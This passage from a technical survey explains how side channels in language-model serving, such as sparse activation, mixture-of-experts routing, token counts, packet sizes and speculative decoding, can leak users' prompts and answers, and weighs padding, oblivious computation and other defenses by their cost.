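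The blurring protected little, since knowing the exact set of selected tokens would have improved the results by only about 2.5 percentage points. The leak was largest for sparse attention that uses a trained predictor to choose tokens. The researchers attribute this to the predictor's more accurate choices, which suggests that better sparse attention may also leak more.

The researchers measured these numbers under conditions that favored the observer. The classifier chose each answer token from a limited set, compiled from similar answers, rather than from the full vocabulary. The researchers built the medical questions from templates and trained the classifiers on thousands of examples of the same task. The observer also relied on the public instructions staying at the same place in memory between requests. The attack would probably recover much less from an open-ended conversation with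 changing instructions.

As a defense, Chen and colleagues randomly replaced some of the tokens that the model had selected. They measured answer quality with ROUGE, which scores overlap with a reference answer. These are the results for financial questions with LLaMA3-8B:

| Selected tokens replaced | Attack success | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.1% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 84.9% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 79.9% | 0.24 |
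| 30% | 72.7% | 0.16 |

Replacing 30% of the tokens reduced answer quality by two thirds, and the attack still succeeded in most cases. Running customers on different graphics processors, or dividing the caches between customers, would stop this observer without harming the answers. Neither measure would stop a host that can observe the same accesses by other means.

### Computing everything or pruning in advance

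The most reliable remedy is ordinary dense computation, which reads every column and every earlier token. It gives up the speed gained by skipping them, which is up to half the speed of sparse feed-forward stages.

The loss may be smaller for a large service, which processes many tokens together, because different tokens activate different neurons. If each of 32 tokens independently activates 1.5% of the neurons, the batch needs about 38% of the columns. If each activates 26%, the batch needs nearly all of them. The program can still skip some arithmetic, but it has to read most of the weights. Skipping neurons therefore saves the most when a machine serves one user at a time, as in the confidential virtual machines that Jo and colleagues studied.

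Another option is to decide in advance what to skip. *Static pruning* permanently removes neurons that contribute little on average, so the smaller network reads the same weights for every input. The choice of weights may reveal something about the model but nothing about the prompt. Attention can similarly use a fixed pattern that depends only on position, such as always reading the most recent 1,000 tokens.

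Static pruning cannot replace input-dependent skipping. In the tiny layer above, each token uses two of the four columns, but the four tokens together use all of them, so removing any column would change the result for two tokens. A neuron that is active for 1.5% of tokens may be essential for those tokens. Similarly, a fixed attention window misses a relevant sentence at the start of a long document. The designer has to accept smaller savings or less accurate answers.

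### Retrieving the active neurons obliviously

The remaining option is to keep choosing neurons according to the input but hide the choice. The program could store the columns in an oblivious RAM, which Jo and colleagues mention as a more principled but higher-overhead defense. A rough calculation suggests that this would move more data than dense computation. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, each Path ORAM access moves 2 × 4 × 15 = 120 columns, by the formula in the previous section. Fetching 240 active columns therefore moves 28,800, while dense computation reads 16,384. Path ORAM would move less data only if fewer than about 137 neurons, or 0.8%, were active. The program would also have to fetch the same number of columns for every token, because the number of active neurons depends on the text.

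TENNOR, the training system by Qu and colleagues, uses a method designed for this problem. It trains networks whose output layer has tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, one for each label the network can assign to a document or product. It selects neurons only in this layer and computes every neuron in the small layer before it.

TENNOR builds on SLIDE, an earlier program that finds active neurons with *locality-sensitive hashing*, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. SLIDE looks at fixed groups of positions in a vector and records which position in each group has the largest value. For example, take the input vector (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3). Among positions 1, 3 and 4, the largest value is at position 4, and among positions 2, 5 and 6, it is at position 2, so the vector goes in bucket (4, 2). SLIDE sorts neurons into buckets the same way, using their weights.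 Neurons in bucket (4, 2) are likely to respond strongly to this input, so SLIDE computes only those.

One bucket may miss important neurons, so SLIDE repeats the search in up to 50 differently arranged tables. TENNOR uses a single table and also searches neighboring buckets, which it finds by replacing a winning position with the second or third best. In the example, (3, 2) is a neighbor because position 3 came second in the first group. TENNOR's method reduced hash table memory by a factor of 50, with almost the same accuracy.

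In an ordinary hash table, the buckets that the program opens would reveal the input. TENNOR hides them as follows:

1. Each input requests the same number of buckets, and the program pads every bucket with dummy neurons to a fixed size of 128. Neurons that do not fit wait in a separate area until the next rebuild.
2. The program puts all requests from a batch of inputs into an oblivious hash table, which it builds by sorting them in a fixed pattern of comparisons.
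3. It goes through all the neuron buckets in order. For each one, it checks the places in the request table where matching requests could be, and uses conditional selection to copy the neurons to those that match.
4. It sorts the requests back into their original order and computes on every slot, including the dummies.
5. After calculating the changes to the weights, it merges duplicate copies of each neuron and writes the results back with another complete pass.

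In the third step, the program goes through every bucket in the same order each time and finds the inputs that need it, whereas the usual search starts from an input and looks up its buckets. Qu and colleagues prove that an observer could simulate the complete sequence of addresses from public information alone.

The guarantee does not cover timing or the positions of non-zero input features, and the proof applies to the algorithm, not the compiled program. The researchers turned off compiler optimization to reduce the risk of the compiler adding new branches. Turning it off probably made the program slower.

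They compared TENNOR with SLIDE running on Path ORAM. These are the times to train on one batch of 32 inputs:

| Neurons in the wide layer | Path ORAM, one thread | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 s | 248 s | 14 to 37 times |
| 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 s | 696 s | 27 to 83 times |
| 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 s | 1,578 s | 157 to 470 times |

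Some of the speedup comes from using more threads, since the Path ORAM version can use only one. But the Path ORAM version provides weaker protection, because SLIDE's own branches and memory accesses still depend on the input after it fetches the neurons.

Even with the improvement, a single pass through the largest dataset, which has almost 1.8 million examples, would take nearly three years on 44 threads.

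Qu and colleagues use Path ORAM as their baseline, not unprotected or dense execution, but another of their measurements allows a rough estimate for dense execution. To hide the positions of the non-zero inputs, they tested a dense version of the network's first layer, which for the largest dataset has about five times as many weights as the wide output layer. It took 1.083 seconds per batch on the same machine. Dense computation of the output layer should therefore take on the order of a second, even with the extra work of training it, whereas TENNOR takes 26 minutes. Since dense computation is already oblivious, it would provide the same protection about a thousand times faster. Its speed also explains why hiding the input positions added so little to TENNOR's running time.

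Padding and copying account for much of the difference. For the largest dataset, each input requests 131 buckets of 128 slots, or 16,768 slots. This is only about 5% of the layer's size, but a batch of 32 inputs requests 536,576 slots, more than the number of neurons in the layer. The program has to move these copies through several rounds of oblivious sorting, which take most of the running time. Peak memory reached 223 gigabytes.

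Inference would take less computation than training because it does not change the weights, so the program could leave out the merging and the second pass. Language models are harder to support because they have a feed-forward stage in every layer, and each layer needs the previous layer's result before it can select neurons. TENNOR supports only one sparse layer, and the researchers leave networks with several to future work. Its hashing also finds only neurons that are likely to be important, while skipping neurons that ReLU sets to zero leaves the answer unchanged.

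The larger problem is that TENNOR reads every bucket, and therefore every neuron, for each batch. It saves multiplications but not memory reads, and Jo and colleagues note that language model inference tends to be limited by memory. The fixed request sizes and the reversed search could help when many inputs share one pass over a very large table. For the feed-forward layers of current language models, dense computation is simpler and almost certainly faster than either form of oblivious retrieval.

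## Can mixture-of-experts routing be hidden?

In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller sub-networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward stage. Each token uses only a few experts, so the model skips weights in much larger blocks than single neurons. Developers choose the number of experts assuming that most will be idle, so an operator who runs all of them does many times the work the model was designed for.

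### How the router chooses

Each of these layers has a *router*, which is a small matrix with one row per expert. For every token, the program does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by the router matrix, which gives a score for each of the E experts.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities with softmax.
3. It picks the k experts with the highest probabilities, a step known as *top-k selection*.
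4. It runs those k experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, if four experts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, the program runs the first two and computes 0.5 times the first output plus 0.3 times the second. Some models rescale the two weights to add up to 1.

A mixture-of-experts design lets developers add weights, and therefore capacity, without adding computation per token. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters but uses 2.7 billion for each token, because it picks 4 of 60 experts. Many leading language models now use this design, some with hundreds of experts, according to *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026).

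### What depends on the text

The text determines which experts run. During decode, someone observing a single answer can link each set of experts to a single token. During prefill, the program usually groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs each expert once on its whole group. An observer may then learn only how many tokens each expert received, which is called its *load*.

The load in turn affects the running time. Large services spread experts over several graphics processors, and a layer cannot finish until the busiest expert has finished. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the busiest expert in the model OLMoE could receive more than seven times the average number of tokens. This ratio cannot exceed E/k, because the busiest expert receives at most all t tokens and the average is tk/E.

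On a single graphics processor, decode time depends mainly on how many different experts the batch needs. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the time for one layer is approximately

bD + aBk

where B is the number of tokens in the batch, D is the number of different experts they use, b is the time to fetch one expert's weights from memory, and a is the time to process one token in one expert. The second term is the same for any text. The first is not: two tokens that pick the same eight experts need eight fetches, and two tokens with no expert in common need 16.

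When the experts are on different processors, the program also has to send each token to the processors that hold its experts and collect the results. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains that the sizes of these messages depend on the routing. Someone who watches the links between processors can therefore learn the load even if the messages are encrypted.

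### Rebuilding text from expert choices

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested how much of a text an observer could recover from the expert choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each.

There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice carries at most about 15 bits, and all 24 layers carry at most 363. The choices are not evenly distributed, so the researchers' measurements lowered this limit to 206 bits, much of which is repeated between layers. But identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes fewer than 18 bits, so the choices could still be enough to identify nearly every token.

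The researchers ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces, and trained two decoders to predict the tokens from the recorded routing choices. A small network that used each token's choices separately predicted 63.1% of tokens correctly. A transformer that used the choices for the whole piece predicted 91.2% correctly on new text, and the right token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time.

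They also replaced some of the recorded choices with random experts to simulate measurement errors or a partial defense. This noise made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it.

The experiment used perfect records of all 24 layers, not hardware measurements, and its training and test data came from the same model. The 91.2% therefore shows how much information the choices contain, not how much a particular observer would obtain. The decoder can also recover useful information from longer texts, but the researchers did not systematically measure how its accuracy changes with length.

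### Traces in hardware

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, looked for the choices in hardware. Their observer was an ordinary program on the same machine as the model. It used four side channels, two on the main processor and two on an Nvidia graphics processor:

| What the observer measured | Processor | What it revealed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| how much of the cache was in use | main | load of each expert | correlation of 0.90 |
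| how quickly each expert's memory page loaded | main | experts used for each token | 99.2% |
| thread counts from Nvidia's performance tool | graphics | load of each expert | correlation of 0.99 |
| which memory addresses the processor had recently translated | graphics | experts used for each token | 94.3% |

With DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which picks 6 of 64 experts, the observer could use the expert load during prefill to identify which of 116 illnesses a short health record described in 99.8% of cases, on either the CPU or the GPU. From the experts used in decode, the observer could recover 92.8% of the answer's tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Many of the wrong guesses were close in meaning, such as "home" for "house".

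The 99.8% figure applies to records that follow a known template. For freely worded prompts, an observer who knew the load perfectly could identify the illness in 57 to 69% of cases with DeepSeek-V2 Lite and 74 to 95% with Qwen1.5-MoE. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The accuracy of reconstructed answers also fell, from over 90% to between 68 and 86%, when the observer had trained on a different subject.

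Other activity on the machine interfered with two of the channels. When three other users ran the same model, the observer identified about 81% of the active experts on the main processor and 68% on the graphics processor. Ding and colleagues report that the interference did not affect the two channels that measured load.

Models with many small experts leaked the most. TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer, revealed the illness in freely worded prompts less than 10% of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest that less specialized experts would reduce the leak, but current models are efficient partly because they use many specialized experts.

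An observer may not need a side channel if the operator records expert choices for monitoring or debugging. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting these records as carefully as the text itself. The records also contain information about the training data. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a given text was in a model's fine-tuning data. At a 1% false-positive rate, using the records raised the share of fine-tuning texts they detected by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with using the model's outputs alone.

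### The cost of running every expert

The simplest way to hide the routing is to run all experts on all tokens and multiply the unselected experts' outputs by zero. The answer stays the same, apart from possible rounding differences, and the trace no longer depends on the router's choice. The program must still pick the top k without secret-dependent branches, for example by sorting the scores with a fixed sequence of comparisons.

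If each token uses k of E experts, B tokens require Bk expert runs. Running every expert on every token requires BE runs, so expert computation grows by a factor of E/k. This factor is 16 for Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, and 8 for gpt-oss-20b. The rest of the model does not change, so if experts account for 80% of the original computation, a factor of 16 makes the total 0.2 + 0.8 × 16 = 13 times as large.

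When decoding a single request, the program reads the weights of 128 experts instead of 8, a 16-fold increase that matches the increase in arithmetic. The extra reads matter more than the extra arithmetic because memory speed usually limits decode.

In a large batch, the program reads most of the experts anyway, as it does with neurons. If routing is uniform, a given token misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/E, and all B tokens miss it with probability (1 − k/E)ᴮ. The expected number of experts in use is therefore

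E(1 − (1 − k/E)ᴮ)

For 128 experts with 8 active, this gives:

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read anyway | Increase in weights read | Increase in expert computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (6%) | 16 times | 16 times |
| 16 | 82 (64%) | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| 32 | 112 (87%) | 1.1 times | 16 times |
| 64 | 126 (98%) | 1.02 times | 16 times |

Real routing is uneven, and the share of experts that a batch uses depends on the model. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of the experts and batches of 64 used 95%.

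At 64 tokens, the extra work is therefore almost entirely arithmetic, and some of it may take no extra time. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor spends more time fetching an expert's weights than computing with them until the expert has at least 100 tokens to process. An expert that processes all 64 tokens is still below this threshold, so decode might slow down by far less than a factor of 16. This prediction comes from a simple model of the hardware, not a measurement, and the extra arithmetic would still use energy.

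Prefill does not have this spare compute. In a step with 2,048 prompt tokens, each expert normally receives 128 on average, which is enough to keep the processor busy. Running every expert on all 2,048 tokens would make the expert layers close to 16 times slower.

As with neurons, fetching only the selected experts through Path ORAM would move more data than reading them all. Each access to a store of 128 experts moves 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 experts' worth of data, so fetching eight experts moves 512. *SecMoE* (2026) selects experts obliviously and computes only those, but it works on encrypted data, where computing with an expert is far slower than in an enclave.

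### Giving every expert the same number of tokens

Lower-overhead schemes keep the router's choices but change how many tokens each expert appears to process. Suppose the router sends each of eight tokens to two of four experts, and the experts receive 7, 4, 3 and 2 tokens. The table counts *slots*, where one slot is room for one token in one expert.

| Scheme | Slots | What the counts reveal | Effect on the output |
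|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 16 | 7, 4, 3 and 2, and which expert has which | none |
| Experts in a new secret order each time | 16 | 7, 4, 3 and 2 | none |
| Fixed capacity of 4 | 16 | nothing | 3 of 16 assignments dropped |
| Padding to the busiest expert | 28 | 7 | none |
| Every expert on every token | 32 | nothing | none |

With a fixed capacity, the first expert drops three tokens, while the last two fill their three empty slots with dummy tokens. A dropped token still passes through its other expert if that one has room. The model carries the token's original vector forward either way, so the loss is usually limited.

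*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for cryptographic inference, where a customer and a server compute an answer together without showing each other the prompt or the weights. Dropping tokens at random reduced accuracy by up to 7%. When each expert instead kept the tokens that the router had assigned to it with the highest probabilities, the models retained 99.2% of their original accuracy on average across eight reasoning tests. The system ran 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than one that ran every expert.

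He and colleagues limit capacity only to save time, and they get similar results. With a limit of 1.5 times the average load, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 64.0 to 63.1 when experts dropped the tokens with the lowest scores, and to 55.1 when they dropped the tokens that came last. But their method does not add dummies, so the loads of the less busy experts remain visible.

Fixed capacity can leak one customer's data to another when they share a batch, because their tokens compete for the same slots. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studied a router in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the batch. This balances the load perfectly, but one customer's tokens can affect which of another's tokens an expert drops, and so change the other customer's answer. By comparing the answers they received themselves,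 the researchers recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 characters in a set of secret words.

The demonstration required very favorable conditions. The researchers had a copy of the model, controlled how the batch was arranged, and could repeat it many times with the same secret. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, adapted them to this kind of router, and rounded the router's weights to make ties more common. Still, the result shows that a scheme can hide the load from the host while creating a new leak to other customers through the output.

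Some methods that speed up decoding also make one customer's output depend on the rest of the batch. Oncescu and colleagues reroute tokens to experts already loaded for other tokens, which made the expert layers of Qwen3-30B 39% faster at 16 tokens. *BASE* (2026) directly limits the number of experts a batch may load.

A service can avoid this dependence by applying the capacity limit to each request separately. This works in prefill, where a request has many tokens. In decode, a request has only one token at a time, and even the smallest capacity, one slot per expert, means running all 128 experts. Fixed capacity therefore saves computation in decode only if different customers' tokens compete for the same slots.

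### Padding to the busiest expert

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured the effect of padding in a model that reads DNA. Each of the model's 24 layers has 8 experts and uses 2 of them per token. The owner of the DNA sequence keeps the router and other small parts of the model on their own computer, encrypts the tokens, and sends them to rented servers that run the experts. The servers compute on the encrypted data, so they see only how many tokens each expert receives.

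The researchers trained a classifier to use these counts to identify which of 16 bacterial genomes a sequence came from. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The system normally sends tokens in blocks of 256 slots, which already rounds the counts up. "Padding to the busiest" below means giving every expert in a layer as many slots as the busiest one.

| Tokens in the sequence | Method | Correct genome | Slots compared with no extra padding |
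|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | blocks of 256 only | 54.9% | 1 |
| 1,024 | padding to the busiest | 8.9% | 1.38 times |
| 1,024 | full padding | 6.25%, by design | 2.71 times |
| 4,096 | blocks of 256 only | 78.8% | 1 |
| 4,096 | padding to the busiest | 23.3% | 1.22 times |

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, padding every expert's load to match the busiest expert's reduced the classifier's accuracy nearly to chance. The time for one sequence rose from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds without encryption. For 4,096 tokens, the classifier was still right almost four times as often as chance, because the busiest expert's load remains visible in each of the 24 layers and is more informative for longer sequences.

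Smaller blocks use fewer slots but reveal more about the input. With blocks of 16 and padding to the busiest expert, the system used 5% fewer slots than with blocks of 256 and no padding, but the classifier identified 25% of the 1,024-token sequences.

The overhead factors look low because the baseline already pads every expert's batch to the size of the busiest expert's. Full padding gives each of the 8 experts room for all 1,024 tokens, or 8,192 slots, which is E/k = 4 times the 2,048 slots the tokens need. Dividing 8,192 by 2.71 shows that the baseline used about 3,000 slots, so its padding increased the work by about 50%.

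Padding would add more computation in a model with more uneven routing. If the busiest expert has seven times the average load, as He and colleagues observed, padding the others to match makes expert computation seven times as large. The amount of padding also varies with the text, so the layer's running time still depends on the input. For a single request in decode, this scheme saves nothing over running every expert, because the busiest expert has one token and padding gives each of the others one too.

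Yang and Liu tested whether the counts can be used to identify a known genome, which is much easier than reconstructing a sequence. A better classifier might extract more information from the padded counts, but full padding leaves none in them.

CipherGenome sorts tokens by expert on the owner's computer, which hides the sorting from its servers. If the whole model runs in an enclave, the host could observe the program copying each token to its expert, even if every expert received the same number of tokens. To hide this, the program would have to copy the tokens with an oblivious sort, as TENNOR does for its neurons. This should be practical, because a token's vector in Qwen3-30B has 2,048 numbers, while a single expert has 4.7 million weights. In CryptoMoE, distributing the tokens and recombining the results added about 18% to computation and communication, even under encryption.

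### Shuffling experts and adding noise

Ding and colleagues suggest running experts in random order, and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest periodically changing which expert is stored where. Neither group measured the effect. Random order alone does not hide the choice of experts from an observer who can see which addresses the program reads. Moving the experts does hide it, but one shuffle helps only until the observer learns to recognize them by how often and in what combinations the model uses them. Shuffling a tokenizer table once also helps only temporarily.

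To prevent this, the program would have to move the experts obliviously before every token. That requires at least one pass over all their weights, which is already enough to run every expert. Occasional shuffling takes less work and does not change the model's output, but an observer can still see how the load is distributed among the experts and how long the busiest one takes.

Adding random noise to the router's scores changes the output, because some tokens go to less suitable experts. Nuriyev and Kulp's test suggests that moderate noise would leave much of the text recoverable, although they added noise to records of the routing, not to the routing itself.

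*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that a router can be a fixed rule instead of a trained network. If the rule used only a token's position, the routing would reveal nothing about the text. But the experts could no longer specialize in particular content, and developers would have to train the model this way from the start. A rule based on the token's identity would reveal more than ordinary routing, because the same token would always go to the same experts.

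### Messages between processors

Hiding the routing in the traffic between graphics processors sometimes adds little traffic. *INC-MoE* (2026) sends every token to every processor, mainly because the regular pattern lets network switches do part of the work. With 64 experts on four processors and 8 experts per token, each token would already go to an average of 2.74 of the three other processors, so sending it to all three adds only about 9% to the traffic. The message sizes then no longer depend on the routing, but each processor's workload still does unless the program pads that too.

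The overhead of sending every token to every processor grows when a service uses more processors. If 128 experts are spread over 32 processors and each token uses 8 experts, a token needs at most 8 processors, so sending it to all 32 makes the traffic about four times as large or more.

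## How can answers of different lengths be made to look alike?

Even if every decode step looks the same from outside, an observer can count the steps, and when the model stops depends on the prompt and the text it has generated so far. The operator usually limits the number of steps, but most answers end long before that limit.

### What the token count reveals

In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used the number of output tokens to infer which language a user was translating into. Tokenizers split text in some languages into more tokens than others, mainly because they learn their vocabularies from text in a few widely used languages. Someone on the network can see roughly how large the encrypted question and answer are and how long the reply takes. Since each decode step takes about the same time, the reply time indicates the number of tokens. A 120-byte translation that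 took 30 steps has 4 bytes per token, and one that took 60 steps has 2. The number of bytes per token, together with the ratio of output bytes to input bytes, often identifies the language.

The researchers tested three translation models on a server in Oregon, with the user in Ohio. After 50 translations by the same user, the observer guessed the language correctly 76 to 83% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Most languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Russian and Arabic, were recognized every time. The server returned each answer in one piece, so turning off streaming does not remove this leak. However, the server handled only one request at a time, which made the timing less noisy than it would be on a busy service.

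Length can also reveal a model's decision. When a model sorts texts into two classes and explains its choice, the explanations for one class tend to be longer. Across 12 such tasks, an observer who knew only the token count could infer Gemma 2 9B's choice 63 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate rose by about 15 points when the examples in the prompt had longer explanations for the class that already tended to get longer ones. With such examples, researchers used timing alone to infer GPT-4o's choice over the internet, and were right 74.7% of the time.

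Asking a model for answers of equal length does not work reliably. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to write a 60-word explanation, the success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemma, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

### What the packets reveal

Streaming gives the observer a sequence of packet sizes and times instead of a single total.

*Whisper Leak* tested whether such sequences reveal that a user is asking about the legality of money laundering. The researchers sent 100 versions of the question and more than 11,000 unrelated questions to 28 models, then trained classifiers to tell them apart. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Packet sizes contributed the most, and classifiers that used only timing scored about 70% on average.

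For the same 17 models, the researchers projected that an observer could identify a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, even if other conversations were 10,000 times as common. This projection is fragile because the test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, judging from the reported percentages. A single false alarm among them would have reduced the projected precision from 100% to about 4%.

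Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the kind of request instead of a single topic. They ran ten open models on their own server and used six categories, including programming, mathematics and summaries. From the response packets alone, their classifiers chose the right category for 67.4% of answers to new prompts, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Using only the total volume of the response, they were right 37.1% of the time. Most of the leak came from packet sizes and timing within the answer, but length alone more than doubled the observer's chances. The study used only ten prompts per category, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

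### Guessing several tokens ahead

*Speculative decoding* makes the pace of an answer depend on its content. It works as follows:

1. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model checks all five in a single step, which takes little longer than generating one token.
3. The program keeps the guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects, and replaces that one with the large model's own token.
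4. The process repeats from there.

Predictable text advances several tokens per step, while difficult text may advance only one. This typically makes generation two to five times faster.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found signs of efficient inference techniques in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long to answer easy requests, such as counting to 100, as difficult ones. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as difficult ones. Using traffic from a single reply on the ChatGPT website, the researchers could tell whether a question was about medicine or programming 79 to 82% of the time. They also identified the reply's language, out of ten, about half the time. For the language test, they compared only the first 400 packets of each reply, so the result does not depend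 on the reply's length.

These patterns can change quickly, so an observer would have to keep collecting new examples. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timing worked for about a month, then did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses packet sizes instead of timing. If the server sends the tokens from each step together, a larger packet means that more of the guessed tokens were correct. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B on a server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. They succeeded 77.6% of the time when the model's word choices were nearly deterministic and 24% of the time when they were much more random. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Simulated server load did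 not affect these results, but it reduced a timing attack's accuracy from 14.4% to 6.4%.

The observer was less accurate without the exact questions, reaching at most 19 to 40% on reworded ones, depending on the speculation method. This suggests that the packet sizes reveal something about the subject, but much less than a match with a known question does.

An *early-exit* network skips its remaining layers once its confidence in the result is high enough, so easy tokens take less time. A service can remove the leaks from early exit and speculation by running every layer and turning speculation off, but it then loses the speedup from both.

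### Hiding sizes and pace from the network

To hide how many tokens a packet contains, a server can pad all packets to the same size. Wei and colleagues found that padding the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes made their attack no better than guessing. They estimated that this requires sending 230 times as much data, but that figure includes only the text of the tokens, which averages about 4.5 bytes per packet. Services also send formatting with each token, around 150 bytes for Claude 3. With formatting included, padding would increase the packet size from about 155 to 1,174 bytes, which is 7.6 times as large.

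Random padding uses less data but protects less. Adding up to 48 bytes to each packet reduced the attack's accuracy nearly to the level of random guessing for two methods of speculation. For a third, which takes its guesses from a database of earlier conversations, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% to about 30%.

A server can also send several tokens together. In simulations for *Whisper Leak*, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with grouping, random padding and dummy packets each lowering the attack's score by less than five points. Grouping also failed to protect some real services. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 84% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent almost 18.

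Dummy packets doubled or tripled the traffic. They reduced the score based on packet sizes from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini, the largest reduction among the eight models tested.

Several providers responded to these findings before publication in November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each streamed piece, as the network company Cloudflare had done after an earlier attack. Mistral and xAI also deployed fixes, while some others declined or did not reply. The researchers judged that random padding reduced the risk enough to make current attacks impractical. *NetEcho* (2025), however, examined seven deployments, called their defenses ineffective, and reported an average success rate of 95% at recovering prompts and answers. That rate depends on how close a reconstruction must be to count as a success, so it is not directly comparable with *Whisper Leak*'s scores.

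A *fixed release rate*, with equal-sized packets at regular intervals, removes the variation in pace instead of blurring it. If several tokens are ready, the extra ones wait, and if none is ready, the server sends an empty packet. Carlini and Nasr calculated the cost from GPT-4o's token timings:

| Interval between packets | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 50 to 300% | almost none |
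| 80 milliseconds | less than 10% | 4 to 13 milliseconds |

This needs less extra bandwidth than older fixed-rate schemes for web traffic, which need over 100% according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), because a model produces text at a fairly steady pace while a web page arrives in irregular bursts. But the calculation covers only the pace, and an observer can still count the packets if they stop when the answer ends.

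### Padding the length

To hide an answer's length from anyone watching the network, the server can add dummy packets until every answer has as many packets as the longest one allowed. If the server sends one packet per token, answers average 300 tokens and the limit is 4,096, it sends 4,096 ÷ 300 ≈ 13.7 times as many packets as it would without padding. At 1,174 bytes per packet, each answer takes 4.8 megabytes.

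The user does not have to wait for the dummy packets, because their device can show when the real answer is complete. But at one packet every 80 milliseconds, the dummy packets continue until five and a half minutes after the start. If the user asks another question before then, the observer learns that the answer had already ended. To prevent this, the user's device would have to delay the question or regularly send dummy messages of its own.

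Dummy packets do not deceive the host of an enclave, who can see that the model has stopped running. To hide the length from the host, the program has to continue the computation. It can keep a bit d that changes from 0 to 1 when the model emits its end token and then stays at 1. At every step, it computes the next token t and outputs

d·f + (1 − d)·t

where f is a filler token that the user's device removes. This is the selection formula that replaces a branch elsewhere, and the loop runs for a fixed number of steps whatever the value of d.

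Full padding therefore takes 13.7 times as many decode steps. If the server is lightly loaded, a dummy sequence may add little time to a batch that is already running, but on a full server it takes the place of a real request. Later steps also take somewhat longer than earlier ones because attention reads more stored tokens.

The measures against the two observers use up different resources:

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
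|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized packets | tokens per packet | network | bandwidth |
| Several tokens per packet | some of the sizes and pace | network | latency |
| Fixed release rate | pace | network | latency if slow, bandwidth if fast |
| Dummy packets after the end | length | network | bandwidth |
| Holding the whole answer until a fixed time | length and pace | network | latency |
| Dummy decode steps | length | host | throughput |

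Padding adds less overhead when answers have similar lengths. Zhang and colleagues estimated that delaying every translation to match the language with the most tokens would add about 13% to the average time for two of their models. For the third, which needs twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, it would add 93%.

### Rounding up to a few lengths

A chat service can reduce the cost by rounding each length up to one of a few allowed values, or *buckets*. Take ten answers of 20, 60, 120, 200, 250, 300, 350, 400, 500 and 800 tokens, which average 300. If there are k allowed lengths, seeing one of them reveals at most log₂ k bits:

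| Allowed lengths | Decode steps for the ten answers | Compared with no padding | Most that one length reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| any up to 4,096 | 3,000 | 1 | 12 bits |
| 16, 32, 64 and so on, doubling up to 4,096 | 3,808 | 1.3 times | 3.2 bits |
| 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 | 4,352 | 1.5 times | 2.3 bits |
| 512 and 4,096 | 8,704 | 2.9 times | 1 bit |
| 4,096 only | 40,960 | 13.7 times | 0 bits |

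Using five buckets therefore removes most of the leaked information and increases computation by about half. The average leak is below 2.3 bits because some buckets are used more often than others. In the example, five answers fall in the first bucket, four in the second and one in the third, so the average leak is about 1.4 bits.

However, the leak adds up over a conversation. The lengths of 20 answers could reveal up to 46 bits, or about 27 at the average rate in the example if the lengths are independent. In the translation experiment, the observer used exact token counts from one of the models and identified the language in 48% of cases after one request and in 82.5% after 50.

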